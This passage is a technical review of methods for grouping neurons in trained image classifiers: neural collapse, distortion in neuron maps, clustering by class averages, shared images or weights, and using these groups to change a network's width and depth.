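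1. The activations for all training images of a class converge on the average for that class, so the differences within the class become negligible.
2. The class averages, measured from the average over all images, become equally long and as far apart in direction as possible. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*C* − 1). For ten classes this is −1/9, an angle of about 96°.
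3. The weights of each output neuron line up with the average of its class.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

If collapse within each class is complete, all images of a class have the same row in the activation table, so each neuron has the same value for every image of that class. Its column is the neuron's response profile with the entries repeated. The correlation between two neurons then depends only on their profiles and the number of images in each class, so a map drawn without labels is still a map of class profiles. Groups of neurons with similar class roles could therefore appear in the last hidden layer as a by-product of long training.

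*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a random-label experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2021) that supported the view that collapse can happen whatever the images look like. A network that has memorised random labels could therefore have neurons whose activity on the training images follows "classes" whose images have nothing in common. Mapping the neurons of such a network would complement the untrained control by showing how much of the grouping comes from fitting labels of any kind.

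Collapse doesn't imply that each neuron belongs to one class. The definition fixes the lengths of the class averages and the angles between them, but the whole arrangement can still be rotated, which changes how individual neurons respond. The table below gives two invented layers for four equally common classes. Each entry lists the activations of the layer's neurons, which are the same for every image of that class.

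| Class | Layer with one class per neuron | Layer with two classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In both layers, any two classes are √2 apart, and the cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is −1/3, as collapse requires for four classes. But in the layer on the right, every neuron fires for class A and one other class. A discriminative neuron map would still give each of these neurons a single colour. The layer on the left has this geometry because its class averages are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and equal in length. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows that subtracting the overall average from any such set produces the arrangement that collapse requires.

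Trained networks can also share neurons between classes in this way. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2023) adds a layer without an activation function before the output and penalises large activations in it. Each class collapses to a single point, and each neuron takes approximately one of two values, with several classes sharing a value. Training without labels can leave neurons even less tied to particular content. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that if the training penalty depends only on how similar pairs of images are in the layer, any rotation of a solution is equally good. In its example, planes and dogs have similar activations on the same neuron.

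Collapse does give one class per neuron in some networks. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove that a network with one hidden ReLU layer ends up with orthogonal class averages under certain strict conditions. Training must start from very small weights, and every pair of inputs must be positively correlated if they share a class and negatively correlated if they don't. Since ReLU activations are never negative, two class averages can be orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both, so every neuron that fires does so for a single class. Using ReLU alone isn't enough, because the invented layer with two classes per neuron has no negative activations either.

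### Whether the 2016 networks had collapsed

The convolutional network for SVHN misclassified only two of the 2,000 training images that Rauber and colleagues examined. This 99.9% accuracy is the level at which Papyan and colleagues place the start of the late phase for this dataset. The fully connected network's accuracy was much lower, at about 82%.

The neuron maps use test images, though, and researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not in a network trained on CIFAR-10. According to Yang and colleagues, Galanti and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that it does. Neuron 460 in the SVHN map is good evidence that collapse was incomplete, because in a fully collapsed layer it would respond equally to every image of a 3.

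Differences of this kind can survive when the standard measures indicate collapse. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five labels until it had collapsed by these measures. Within each pair, the activations still formed two clusters that matched the original classes. The researchers separated these clusters without using the original labels and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It recognised the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The activations for light and dark threes could form separate clusters in the same way, although the SVHN labels don't distinguish them.

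Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of collapse in most hidden layers, and typically more in the later ones. Rauber and colleagues mapped the last hidden layer, where class-related groups should therefore be clearest. Groups in an earlier layer will probably be less clear, which isn't a sign that the layer is faulty.

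A layer can carry a lot of class structure without having collapsed, so finding class-related activity in a layer isn't enough to conclude that it has collapsed. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the sign of each activation in the last hidden layer, which for a ReLU neuron means whether it is on or off. They gave each test image the most common class among the training images with the most similar on/off patterns. In sufficiently large networks, this was about as accurate as the full network. The result held across 540 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of CIFAR, even though the networks were far from collapse. It concerns the pattern over the whole layer, so single neurons might still respond to many classes.

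### Distortion in the layout

A flat map can misplace neurons even when every correlation is correct. In the invented example, P and Q are each 0.37 from R. A flat map that preserves these two distances can place P and Q at most 0.74 apart, but their dissimilarity is 0.80, so no exact map of these neurons exists. The arrangement with the lowest raw stress is a straight line with P and Q on either side of R and S. P and Q are 0.77 apart, and each is 0.38 from the middle.

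That error is small, but it can be much larger with ten classes. Suppose a layer has ten groups of neurons, and the neurons in each group fire equally on every image of the group's own class and on nothing else. Every group would then be 0.89 from every other group. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far apart, and ten such points need nine dimensions. MDS therefore has to draw some groups closer together than others, even though the actual distances are equal. If the groups for 3 and 5 are neighbours on a discriminative neuron map, their closeness may be unrelated to how the network treats those digits.

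Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) warn in *Mind the Gaps* that such distortion can mislead users and is not always easy to recognise. A common check is normalized stress, √[Σ(*d* − *D*)² / Σ*d*²], which is 0 for a perfect map and about 0.04 for the four invented neurons. However, it depends on the size of the map. Doubling the map's width and height raises its normalized stress to 1, the same score as a map that puts all the neurons on a single point. On a dataset of iris flowers, Smelser and colleagues found that at some sizes a random arrangement scored better than either MDS or t-SNE. They propose scale-normalized stress, which first resizes the map to fit the original distances as well as possible. For the invented neurons, it stays at about 0.04 at any size.

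A Shepard diagram plots each pair's distance on the map against its original dissimilarity, showing the error for each pair. The rank correlation between the two indicates whether larger dissimilarities correspond to larger distances. It is 1 for the invented neurons because the map stretches and shrinks their distances without changing the order.

Two other measures, trustworthiness and continuity, assess each point's neighbourhood. Trustworthiness falls when a map shows false neighbours, which could make unrelated neurons look like a group. Continuity falls when the map separates true neighbours, which could split a real group in two.

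Rauber and colleagues advised readers to check maps with measures of this kind and discard the poor ones. If a map has high quality, they wrote, its patterns "are actually present in the data". Alexandru Telea, one of the four researchers, has since shown that this is too optimistic. *Necessary but not Sufficient* (Machado, Behrisch and Telea, 2025) shows that the accepted measures can't establish on their own that a map's patterns are accurate. In an example from Telea (2025), a deliberately distorted map still had a trustworthiness of 0.98 and a continuity of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for both on the original map. Its neighbourhood hit fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

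An analyst who notices a group of neurons on the map can get around this problem by checking the original table of dissimilarities to see whether the group's members are closer to one another than to other neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, this check needs only the 130,816 dissimilarities that MDS started from.

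## Clustering neurons by class averages, shared image patches or connections

On the correlation map, P and Q are far apart, while R and S are at the same point. A designer who wants to know which neurons respond to class A would want P and Q together and R and S apart. Researchers have therefore also grouped neurons by their average response to each class, by the images that activate them most, and by the weights that connect them. These methods group neurons with clustering algorithms, whereas Rauber and colleagues looked for groups by eye.

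### Clustering response profiles

CNNVis, the inspection tool that Liu and colleagues built, takes one layer's activations on the labelled training images and produces a set of neuron groups in three steps:

1. It computes each neuron's response profile.
2. It treats each profile as a point in a space with one dimension per class, and clusters the points with K-Means or MeanShift.
3. It selects the neurons nearest the centre of each cluster to represent that cluster on screen.

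K-Means needs the number of clusters in advance and places that many centres among the neurons' profiles. It assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons' profiles, and repeats these two steps until no neuron changes cluster. MeanShift needs a search radius instead. Starting from each neuron's profile, it moves repeatedly to the average of all profiles within the radius, and neurons whose paths end in the same place form a cluster. Liu and colleagues offer MeanShift for experts who don't know how many clusters to expect, but the radius still affects how many they get.

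In the invented example, P and Q both have the profile (1.5, 0, 0), so the distance between them is 0. R's profile is (2, 0, 0) and S's is (0, 2, 2), so they are √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.46 apart, the largest distance in the layer. T, which has no position on the correlation map, has an ordinary profile of (1, 1, 1). Dead neurons have a profile of all zeros, so CNNVis can collect them in one cluster.

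With three clusters, the best K-Means solution groups P, Q and R together and puts S and T in separate clusters. This grouping is a sensible summary of which classes activate each neuron, but a poor guide to which neurons are redundant, because it joins P to Q and separates R from S.

Distances between profiles also depend on how strongly neurons fire. A neuron with the profile (10, 0, 0) is 8 away from R, more than twice S's distance from R, although the next layer could cancel the difference with a smaller weight. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two profiles and ignores their lengths, would treat this neuron and R as identical. Liu and colleagues use it only to order the neurons within a cluster, so that similar rows are next to each other in the display.

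CNNVis also lets experts drag a neuron from one cluster to another. One expert found a detector of colour patches in a cluster of mostly stripe detectors and moved it to a cluster of colour detectors. The expert could see the mismatch because CNNVis shows the image patches that activate each neuron most. Class averages are probably a poor guide in early layers, where a colour detector and a stripe detector can have similar averages on every class. Moving neurons by hand makes the display more useful, but the edited clusters are no longer independent evidence that neurons fall into groups.

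### Pure and impure clusters

Liu and colleagues call a cluster "pure" if the image patches that most activate its neurons come from one class, and "impure" if they come from several. They want impure clusters in early layers, where neurons should detect many features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They want pure clusters in late layers, where the network should already have separated the classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the number of impure clusters fell towards the later layers, and all the clusters in the last convolutional layer looked pure. An expert then used purity to compare networks of different depths and widths.

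The expert judged purity by eye, from a few patches per neuron. By this standard, the butterfly neuron in AlexNet would look pure although it misses most Monarchs, and S would look impure because both B and C activate it most strongly.

CNNVis groups neurons with similar class averages, so neurons that respond much more strongly to the same class than to any other will usually form a pure cluster. Because purity is partly a result of the method, an impure cluster in a late layer is a more useful finding. It may mean that the neurons don't distinguish two classes, or that the expert asked for too few clusters.

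### Neurons that respond to the same images

Class averages describe a neuron poorly if it detects something that many classes share. In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) group neurons without using class labels. They applied their method to InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier with 1,000 classes, and its training set of 1.2 million photographs.

The first stage ranks images by the highest value in each neuron's activation map and keeps the top 200 for each neuron. The similarity of two neurons in a layer is the number of top images they share, divided by the number of distinct images in the two sets combined. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 0 for sets with no images in common and 1 for identical sets.

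To avoid comparing every pair of neurons, Park and colleagues use a shortcut called min-hashing. They number all the images in a random order and record the lowest number among each neuron's top images. The chance that two neurons have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*. Park and colleagues repeat this with 6,000 random orders, arranged in *b* = 2,000 bands of *r* = 3, and group two neurons if they match on all three numbers in at least one band. The probability of this is

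1 − (1 − *sʳ*)*ᵇ*

Two neurons that share 40 of their 200 top images have a 94% chance of joining the same group. The chance is 25% if they share 20 images and 3% if they share 10. These overlaps are small, but two random sets of 200 images would almost never share even one.

The second stage divides these groups further. Car detectors and road detectors share many top images because cars and roads appear in the same photographs, but the two kinds of detector respond to different parts of each image. Park and colleagues take up to 100 of a group's top images and mark where each neuron's activation map is above zero. They compare the marked positions using the same kind of hashing, now with 20 bands of 15. Two neurons whose marked positions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 on an image have a 99% chance of matching, compared with 51% at 0.8 and 1% at 0.6.

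The second stage is much less strict than these figures suggest, because a match on any one image is enough to keep two neurons together. If the matches on different images are independent, two neurons with a similarity of 0.6 on all 100 images have about a 60% chance of staying together. The cut-off at zero also ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so two neurons that are slightly active everywhere would match perfectly. Still, the second stage can make fine distinctions. In an early layer, it separated detectors for curves of different orientations, which the first stage had grouped together.

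The first-stage similarity gives a new result for the invented neurons. If a neuron's top images are the ones on which its activation is highest, P's top image is image 1, Q's is image 2, R's are images 1 and 2, and S's are images 3 to 6.

| Pair | Correlation distance, 1 − \|*r*\| | Distance between profiles | Similarity of top images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
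| R and S | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Shared images separate P from Q, as correlation does, and R from S, as class averages do.

Park and colleagues also found a group of neurons not tied to any class. They projected the neurons from all layers together, placing neurons close to each other if they often share top images, and noticed a few far from the rest. These neurons detect watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of anything. Four of them, in one late layer, also formed a group in the clustering. Grouping by class averages would probably have hidden what these neurons detect, because a watermark detector's average on a class depends on how many of that class's photographs have watermarks.

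### Whether people recognise the groups

To test whether the groups made sense to people, Park and colleagues recruited 244 online workers, who made 3,374 judgements. Each question showed image patches for six neurons. In most questions, five came from one group and the sixth was drawn at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were drawn at random. The workers picked out any neurons they thought belonged together and wrote a short label for them.

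| Source of the neurons | Rate of wrongly including a neuron | Area under the curve | Similarity of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Random neurons or chance | 30.6% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a larger share of workers selected a randomly drawn true member than a randomly drawn intruder. The 0.30 in the last column is the average similarity between labels for different sets of neurons.

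The automatic groups were almost as recognisable as those chosen by hand. But the intruder could come from any layer, and an edge detector from an early layer is easy to spot among five dog-face detectors. The experiment supports the claim that a group's members look alike, but is weaker evidence that the boundaries between similar groups are correct. It also did not test whether the network uses a group's members in the same way. Park and colleagues suggest removing neurons and measuring the change in accuracy as a further check.

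### Splitting a neuron's images before grouping

NeuroCartography can't divide a polysemantic neuron between groups. Park and colleagues give the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, allow a neuron to belong to several groups. Their method analyses one class at a time:

1. It takes images that the network assigns to the class and cuts them into patches of three sizes, about 2,500 in all.
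2. Starting from the class's output neuron, it works backwards through the layers. For each neuron it reaches, it finds the 50 patches that activate the neuron most and selects the 16 neurons in the previous layer that influence it most on those patches.
3. It divides each selected neuron's top patches into "semantic groups" of similar patches. To compare patches, it uses the average activation of every filter in the layer.
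4. It clusters the semantic groups of all the selected neurons in a layer. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if at least one semantic group from each falls in the same cluster.

The second step measures influence with integrated gradients. It raises the earlier neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the later neuron's sensitivity to that activation across the steps, and multiplies the average by the actual activation. NeurFlow is therefore the only one of these methods that measures a neuron's effect as well as its activity.

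Both clustering steps use agglomerative clustering, which starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. To decide how many semantic groups a neuron has, Cao and colleagues use the silhouette score. If *a* is an item's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

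(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The average over all items is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. Cao and colleagues try two or more groups and keep the number that gives the highest average. A neuron with only one role therefore still gets at least two semantic groups, though the final step may put similar groups in the same cluster.

NeurFlow takes its patches from images of one predicted class, so it can separate a neuron's responses to petals from its responses to wings in photographs of bees. But if a neuron responds to both cats and lorries, the analysis of a cat class would usually include only its cat patches, and the neuron would appear to have a single role.

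Cao and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) matter to the output. Across 50 classes, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random ones had very little effect. When the researchers instead kept only the selected neurons, accuracy stayed much higher than when they kept only random ones, although the results were unstable with four or eight selected neurons rather than 16.

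These results support NeurFlow's selection of neurons rather than how it groups them. A test on the class "bee" comes closer to testing the groups. In ResNet-50, NeurFlow found separate groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Many images that the network had mislabelled as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Switching off the neurons in these groups changed the prediction, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

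Random neurons are a weak comparison, because NeurFlow's groups contain only neurons already selected for their influence. A stricter control would switch off the same number of influential neurons, chosen at random. The best evidence for the grouping is that each group affected different images. When Cao and colleagues switched off a group, the images whose bee score fell most were ones showing that group's feature.

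### Clusters in the weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a trained network as a graph, without using any images. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. For two filters in neighbouring layers, the strength is the sum of the absolute weights that link them. A good cluster has strong connections inside it and weak connections to the rest of the network. Connections only link different layers, so these clusters run across layers, unlike neuron groups.

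When the sign is ignored, a strong negative weight counts as much as a strong positive one in grouping two neurons. CNNVis also displays connections between clusters, but Liu and colleagues average the positive and negative weights separately because strong connections of opposite sign could cancel out in a single average.

Filan and colleagues use the normalized cut, or n-cut, to measure how well the clusters are separated. For each cluster, they add up the strength of the connections that leave it and divide by the total connection strength of its neurons. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all clusters, so a low value means well-separated clusters. Suppose that neurons K and L feed neurons M and N, with weights of 3 for K–M and L–N and 1 for K–N and L–M. Each neuron's connections add up to 4, so the clusters {K, M} and {L, N} each have a total of 8. Two connections of weight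 1 leave each cluster, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5.

Finding the lowest n-cut in a large network would take too long, so the researchers use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm computes the normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes each connection relative to the total strength of a neuron's connections. The first 12 eigenvectors of this matrix give every neuron 12 coordinates, and neurons that are strongly connected to each other tend to get similar coordinates. K-Means then uses these coordinates to sort the neurons into 12 clusters.

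A low n-cut could result simply from a layer having a few large weights and many near zero. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network the same way, and repeat this 50 times. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but changes which neurons they connect. In the four-neuron example, two weights of 3 and two of 1 can be placed in six equally likely ways. Two of these give an n-cut of 0.5. In the other four, the large weights meet at one neuron, so the lowest possible n-cut is about 1.07. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the sizes of its weights can't fully explain the difference, so their arrangement must be responsible.

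The researchers also tested the effect of pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during further training.

| Network and training | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, penalty on absolute weights | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
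| Small convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Each of the six downloaded ImageNet classifiers had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. The difference can be tiny, though. The trained ResNet-50 scored 4.125, and its shuffled versions averaged 4.185.

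Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it. For the fully connected networks with dropout and pruning, this share was about 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. These clusters are far from separate modules, even though chance alone wouldn't produce them. Results for convolutional networks are inconsistent, so a designer can't assume that a network's weights contain such clusters.

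Another experiment shows that such clusters don't require meaningful classes. Filan and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten memorised the labels, and after pruning, all had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. With 60,000 random images, which the networks failed to memorise, the difference disappeared. So the clusters seem to come from learning, even when the networks only memorise random labels.

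There is some evidence that clusters reflect separate calculations. The researchers trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, a task in which a different part of the network could process each digit. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions. The gap was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04) when the two digits were always in the same class and the label was that class. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines did not form clearer clusters than networks trained on either kind alone.

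### Choosing a basis, a number of clusters and a set of images

The methods answer different questions, so disagreement between them doesn't mean that one is wrong.

| What the method compares | Question about the neurons |
|---|---|
| Activations on each image, by correlation | Which of them carry nearly the same signal? |
| Average activation on each class | Which of them respond to the same classes? |
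| Images or patches with the highest activations | Which of them respond most to the same visual content? |
| Weights | Which of them have strong connections with one another? |

A designer looking for neurons to remove should start with correlation, because it finds pairs like R and S. Class averages are better for finding classes that activate few neurons, and top patches are better for showing what a neuron detects within a class.

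The number of clusters can change the groups even when the basis for clustering stays the same. With two clusters, the best K-Means solution for the invented profiles groups T with S, although T carries no information about the class. With three, T is on its own, and with four, R also separates from P and Q. The silhouette score is highest for two clusters, at 0.60, and falls to 0.48 for three and 0.40 for four. Yet T's silhouette in the two-cluster solution is slightly negative because T is closer on average to P, Q and R than to S.

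The choice of quality measure can also change which clustering ranks best. Alicioglu and Sun (2024), in *Visual Analytics in Explaining Neural Networks with Neuron Clustering*, grouped neurons with similar activations to simplify the diagram of a network trained on a table of health data. Drawing clusters instead of single neurons reduced clutter by 54% for neurons and 88.7% for connections. For the first hidden layer, K-Means produced five clusters, MeanShift six and hierarchical clustering four. K-Means had the best silhouette score, at 0.632, barely ahead of hierarchical clustering at 0.630, but MeanShift did best on another common measure, the Davies–Bouldin score. Any of these cluster counts may be good enough for simplifying a diagram, but the results are weak evidence that the layer contains exactly five kinds of neuron.

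The size of a cluster also affects how an analyst interprets it. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a cluster of three neurons covers the face and foot of a cat in one image, while a cluster of 36 covers its whole body. An analyst could describe the same neurons as detecting parts of a cat or the whole cat, depending on where they cut the tree of clusters.

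Filan and colleagues varied the number of clusters for 40 pruned, fully connected networks and compared each network with 320 shuffled versions. With four clusters, 37 of the networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions. The count was 40 with seven clusters, 39 with ten and zero with two, so a designer who had tried only two clusters would have concluded that the weights had no cluster structure.

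Every method except weight clustering also depends on the choice of images. Cao and colleagues varied the number of top patches per neuron from 30 to 190 and found that, on average, at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons stayed the same as with 50 patches. This suggests that the number of patches matters little, but all the patches came from images of a single predicted class. Leaving out one style of image can have a much larger effect. Without image 1 in the invented table, P would be a dead neuron, and the distance between the profiles of P and Q would rise from 0 to 3.

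## Changing a network's width and depth

Neuron groups are useful to a designer if they suggest a worthwhile change to the network. Designers use CNNVis and two later tools in much the same way: they find a pattern in a layer's neurons, infer a suspected fault from it, and edit the network in response.

| Pattern | Suspected fault | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Several neurons in a layer have nearly identical activity | The layer is too wide | Remove or merge neurons |
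| Neurons near the output respond equally to several classes | The network is too narrow or too shallow | Add neurons or layers |
| No neuron fires on most images of a class | The layer lacks features for that class | Add neurons |
| Some neurons in a layer are dead | The layer is too wide | Remove them |
| Most neurons are dead, especially in later layers | Training has failed | Change how the network trains |

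The same pattern can have more than one cause, so the designer tests each edit by retraining the network and checking its accuracy.

### Why some CIFAR-10 networks did worse

An expert who worked with Liu and colleagues used CNNVis to study a base network for CIFAR-10 and six variants. The base network has ten convolutional layers in four groups, followed by two fully connected layers. The shallow variant leaves out the last group, and the deep variant doubles the number of convolutional layers. The other four range from a quarter of the base width to four times it.

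| Network | Convolutional layers | Test error | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 7 | 11.94% | – | – |
| Base | 10 | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Deep | 20 | 14.77% | – | – |
| Four times the width | 10 | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Twice the width | 10 | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Half the width | 10 | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| A quarter of the width | 10 | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

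The expert focused on cars and trucks, which are easy to confuse. The last convolutional layers of the shallow network had many more impure clusters than those of the base network. The expert concluded that a network with too few layers often can't separate similar classes.

The expert found a different problem in the deep network by looking at its weights rather than its neuron groups. In several consecutive layers, almost all the weights were positive. The inputs to these layers come from ReLUs and are never negative, so the weighted sums were mostly positive, and the next ReLU passed them on unchanged. Such layers are close to linear. A chain of linear layers can do no more than a single one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

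This redundancy explains why the extra layers didn't help, but not why the error rose by more than three percentage points. Plain networks often become harder to train as they get deeper. The training loss would have shown whether that happened here, but Liu and colleagues report it only for the base network and the width variants.

The network with four times the base width had a very low training loss and a high test loss, a sign that it had overfit, learning details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Its later layers looked much like those of the base network, but in its early layers several neurons detected almost the same features and had very similar activations. The narrowest network had ordinary early layers but several impure clusters in its last convolutional layer. One contained three truck neurons and a neuron that responded about equally to trucks and cars.

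Impure clusters appeared both in a network with too few layers and in one with too few neurons, so an expert who saw only the clusters couldn't have told whether to add layers or neurons.

The experts had also already trained every variant, so they knew each one's error. The clusters helped them explain why the base network did best, but they didn't need the clusters to identify it. The ranking is itself partly uncertain, because Liu and colleagues report one error per network, and the base network and the one with twice its width differ by only 14 errors on 10,000 test images.

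CNNVis could be more useful for deciding which layer to change. The expert said it helped locate candidate layers, and in the widest network these were the early ones. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by narrowing only those layers and retraining, but they report no such experiment.

### Dead neurons in a failed training run

In another case study, CNNVis did lead to a change to the network. The expert who had designed the base network replaced its softmax output and usual loss with a hinge loss, which penalises the network unless the correct class scores higher than every other class by a set margin. The loss fell to about 2.0 then stopped falling, and accuracy was still poor.

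CNNVis showed that most of the weights were barely changing and that the great majority were negative. The expert then found clusters in which every neuron's average activation was zero on every class. The share of these dead neurons grew from the early layers to the late ones.

The negative weights explain the dead neurons, because the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative. For example, inputs of 3 and 1 with weights of −1 and −2 give −5, which the next ReLU turns into 0. A neuron that outputs zero on every image gets no gradient to adjust its weights, so it stays dead.

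The expert added batch normalization before every ReLU. For each neuron, this step takes the weighted sums for a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Sums of −5, −3 and −1 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so a neuron that did not fire on any of the three images now fires on one. The repaired network reached an error of 9.43%.

This is the best evidence for CNNVis, because the expert had given up after a long time trying to find the fault by printing debugging information. It is weaker evidence for clustering, since a simple count of dead neurons in each layer would have revealed the same pattern. The repaired network had both a new loss and batch normalization, and Liu and colleagues don't report how the base network performs with batch normalization alone, so the improvement over the base network's 11.33% doesn't measure the tool's value.

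### Activation occurrence maps

*A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps* (Garcia, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes a more systematic way to edit a trained network. Falcão and Telea, who had worked on the 2016 neuron maps, were co-authors.

Their method counts how often a filter fires instead of averaging how strongly it fires, because two filters can detect the same feature at different strengths. For each filter and each class, an activation occurrence map gives the share of the class's training images on which the filter fires at each position:

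*M*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*n*) Σ *U*(*a*(*i*, *j*))

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the filter's activation at row *i* and column *j* for one image, *U* is 1 if that activation is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the *n* images of the class. Each value in the map is therefore the filter's coverage of the class at one position. If the activation in the top left corner is positive for 300 of 1,000 images, the map's value there is 0.3.

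To compare two filters, Garcia and colleagues take the absolute difference between their maps and average it over all positions and classes. A value near 0 marks the filters as possibly redundant. To see which classes a filter separates, they compute a selectivity map for each class by subtracting each of the other classes' occurrence maps from that class's own map and averaging the differences. Selectivity ranges from −1, for a position that fires on every other class but never on this one, to 1, for a position that fires on this class but never on any other. To get a filter's overall score, they average its selectivity for each class and add up the absolute differences between these averages over all pairs of classes.

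The method works for the five invented neurons if we treat each one as a filter with a single position. Each pair of classes counts once in the scores below.

| Neuron | Share of images on which it fires (A, B, C) | Selectivity (A, B, C) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, each | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.5 |
| R | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 3 |
| S | 0, 1, 1 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
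| T | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The score correctly rejects T and, unlike the class selectivity index, ranks S as highly as R. But the comparison between filters has the same flaw as clustering by class averages. P and Q have a difference of 0, so a designer would remove one of them, even though they fire on different images. If the layer contained only P and Q, removing Q would make image 2 look the same as every image of B and C. R and S carry the same information but have the largest possible difference, so the designer would keep both.

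Comparing activations image by image would avoid this. Garcia and colleagues thought it would take too much computation for a whole training set, though Rauber and colleagues had done it with a sample of 2,000 images.

Another weakness of the overall score is that it averages over positions. A filter that fires at the top of one digit and the bottom of another could score near zero, even though its maps clearly distinguish the two.

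### Editing one layer at a time

Garcia and colleagues use the maps for three tasks:

- **Removing filters.** A designer removes filters that respond alike to every class, and keeps only the highest-scoring filter from each group with similar maps. Resetting the unwanted filters to new starting weights is an alternative.
- **Adding filters.** If two or more classes always activate the same filters, the layer is probably too small.
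- **Adding layers.** If many neurons in the last hidden layer still fire for several classes, the network is probably too shallow.

The designer trains and tests a network, examines the maps, makes one edit and retrains. If accuracy falls noticeably, the designer undoes the edit. The loop ends when every further edit would lose too much accuracy, the result is good enough, or time runs out. The designer works from the first layer to the last and freezes each edited layer so that later training can't change its remaining filters.

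Garcia and colleagues tested the method on a small MNIST network with 96.96% accuracy and a larger CIFAR-10 network with 80.54% accuracy.

| Network | Edited layer | Filters before | Filters after | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First of two | 16 | 5 | 96.93% |
| MNIST | Second of two | 16 | not stated | 97.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | First of six | 64 | 20 | 81.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sixth of six | 64 | 35 | 80.43% |

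In the first layer of the MNIST network, three filters were not selective for any class. The others formed five groups, such as filters that fire inside the digit and filters that fire along its upper edge. The researchers kept one filter from each group. Retraining for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) restored the accuracy almost completely.

These results show that the networks had more filters than they needed. They are weaker evidence that editing improved accuracy, because every edit came with extra training. The MNIST network started below the 98.52% that Rauber and colleagues reached with a fully connected design, so more training alone may have improved it. Training the unedited network for the same extra time would have separated the effect of editing from the effect of training. The loop also uses accuracy to decide which edits to keep, so if a designer measures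 accuracy on the same test images each time, some of the gain may be luck.

All the edits removed filters, so adding filters or layers remained untested. For the sixth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the maps supported both removing filters and adding them. Many of the layer's filters rarely fired for any class, but none fired on nearly all cats or nearly all deer. Garcia and colleagues concluded that this layer or an earlier one needed more filters for those classes, but they only made the layer smaller.

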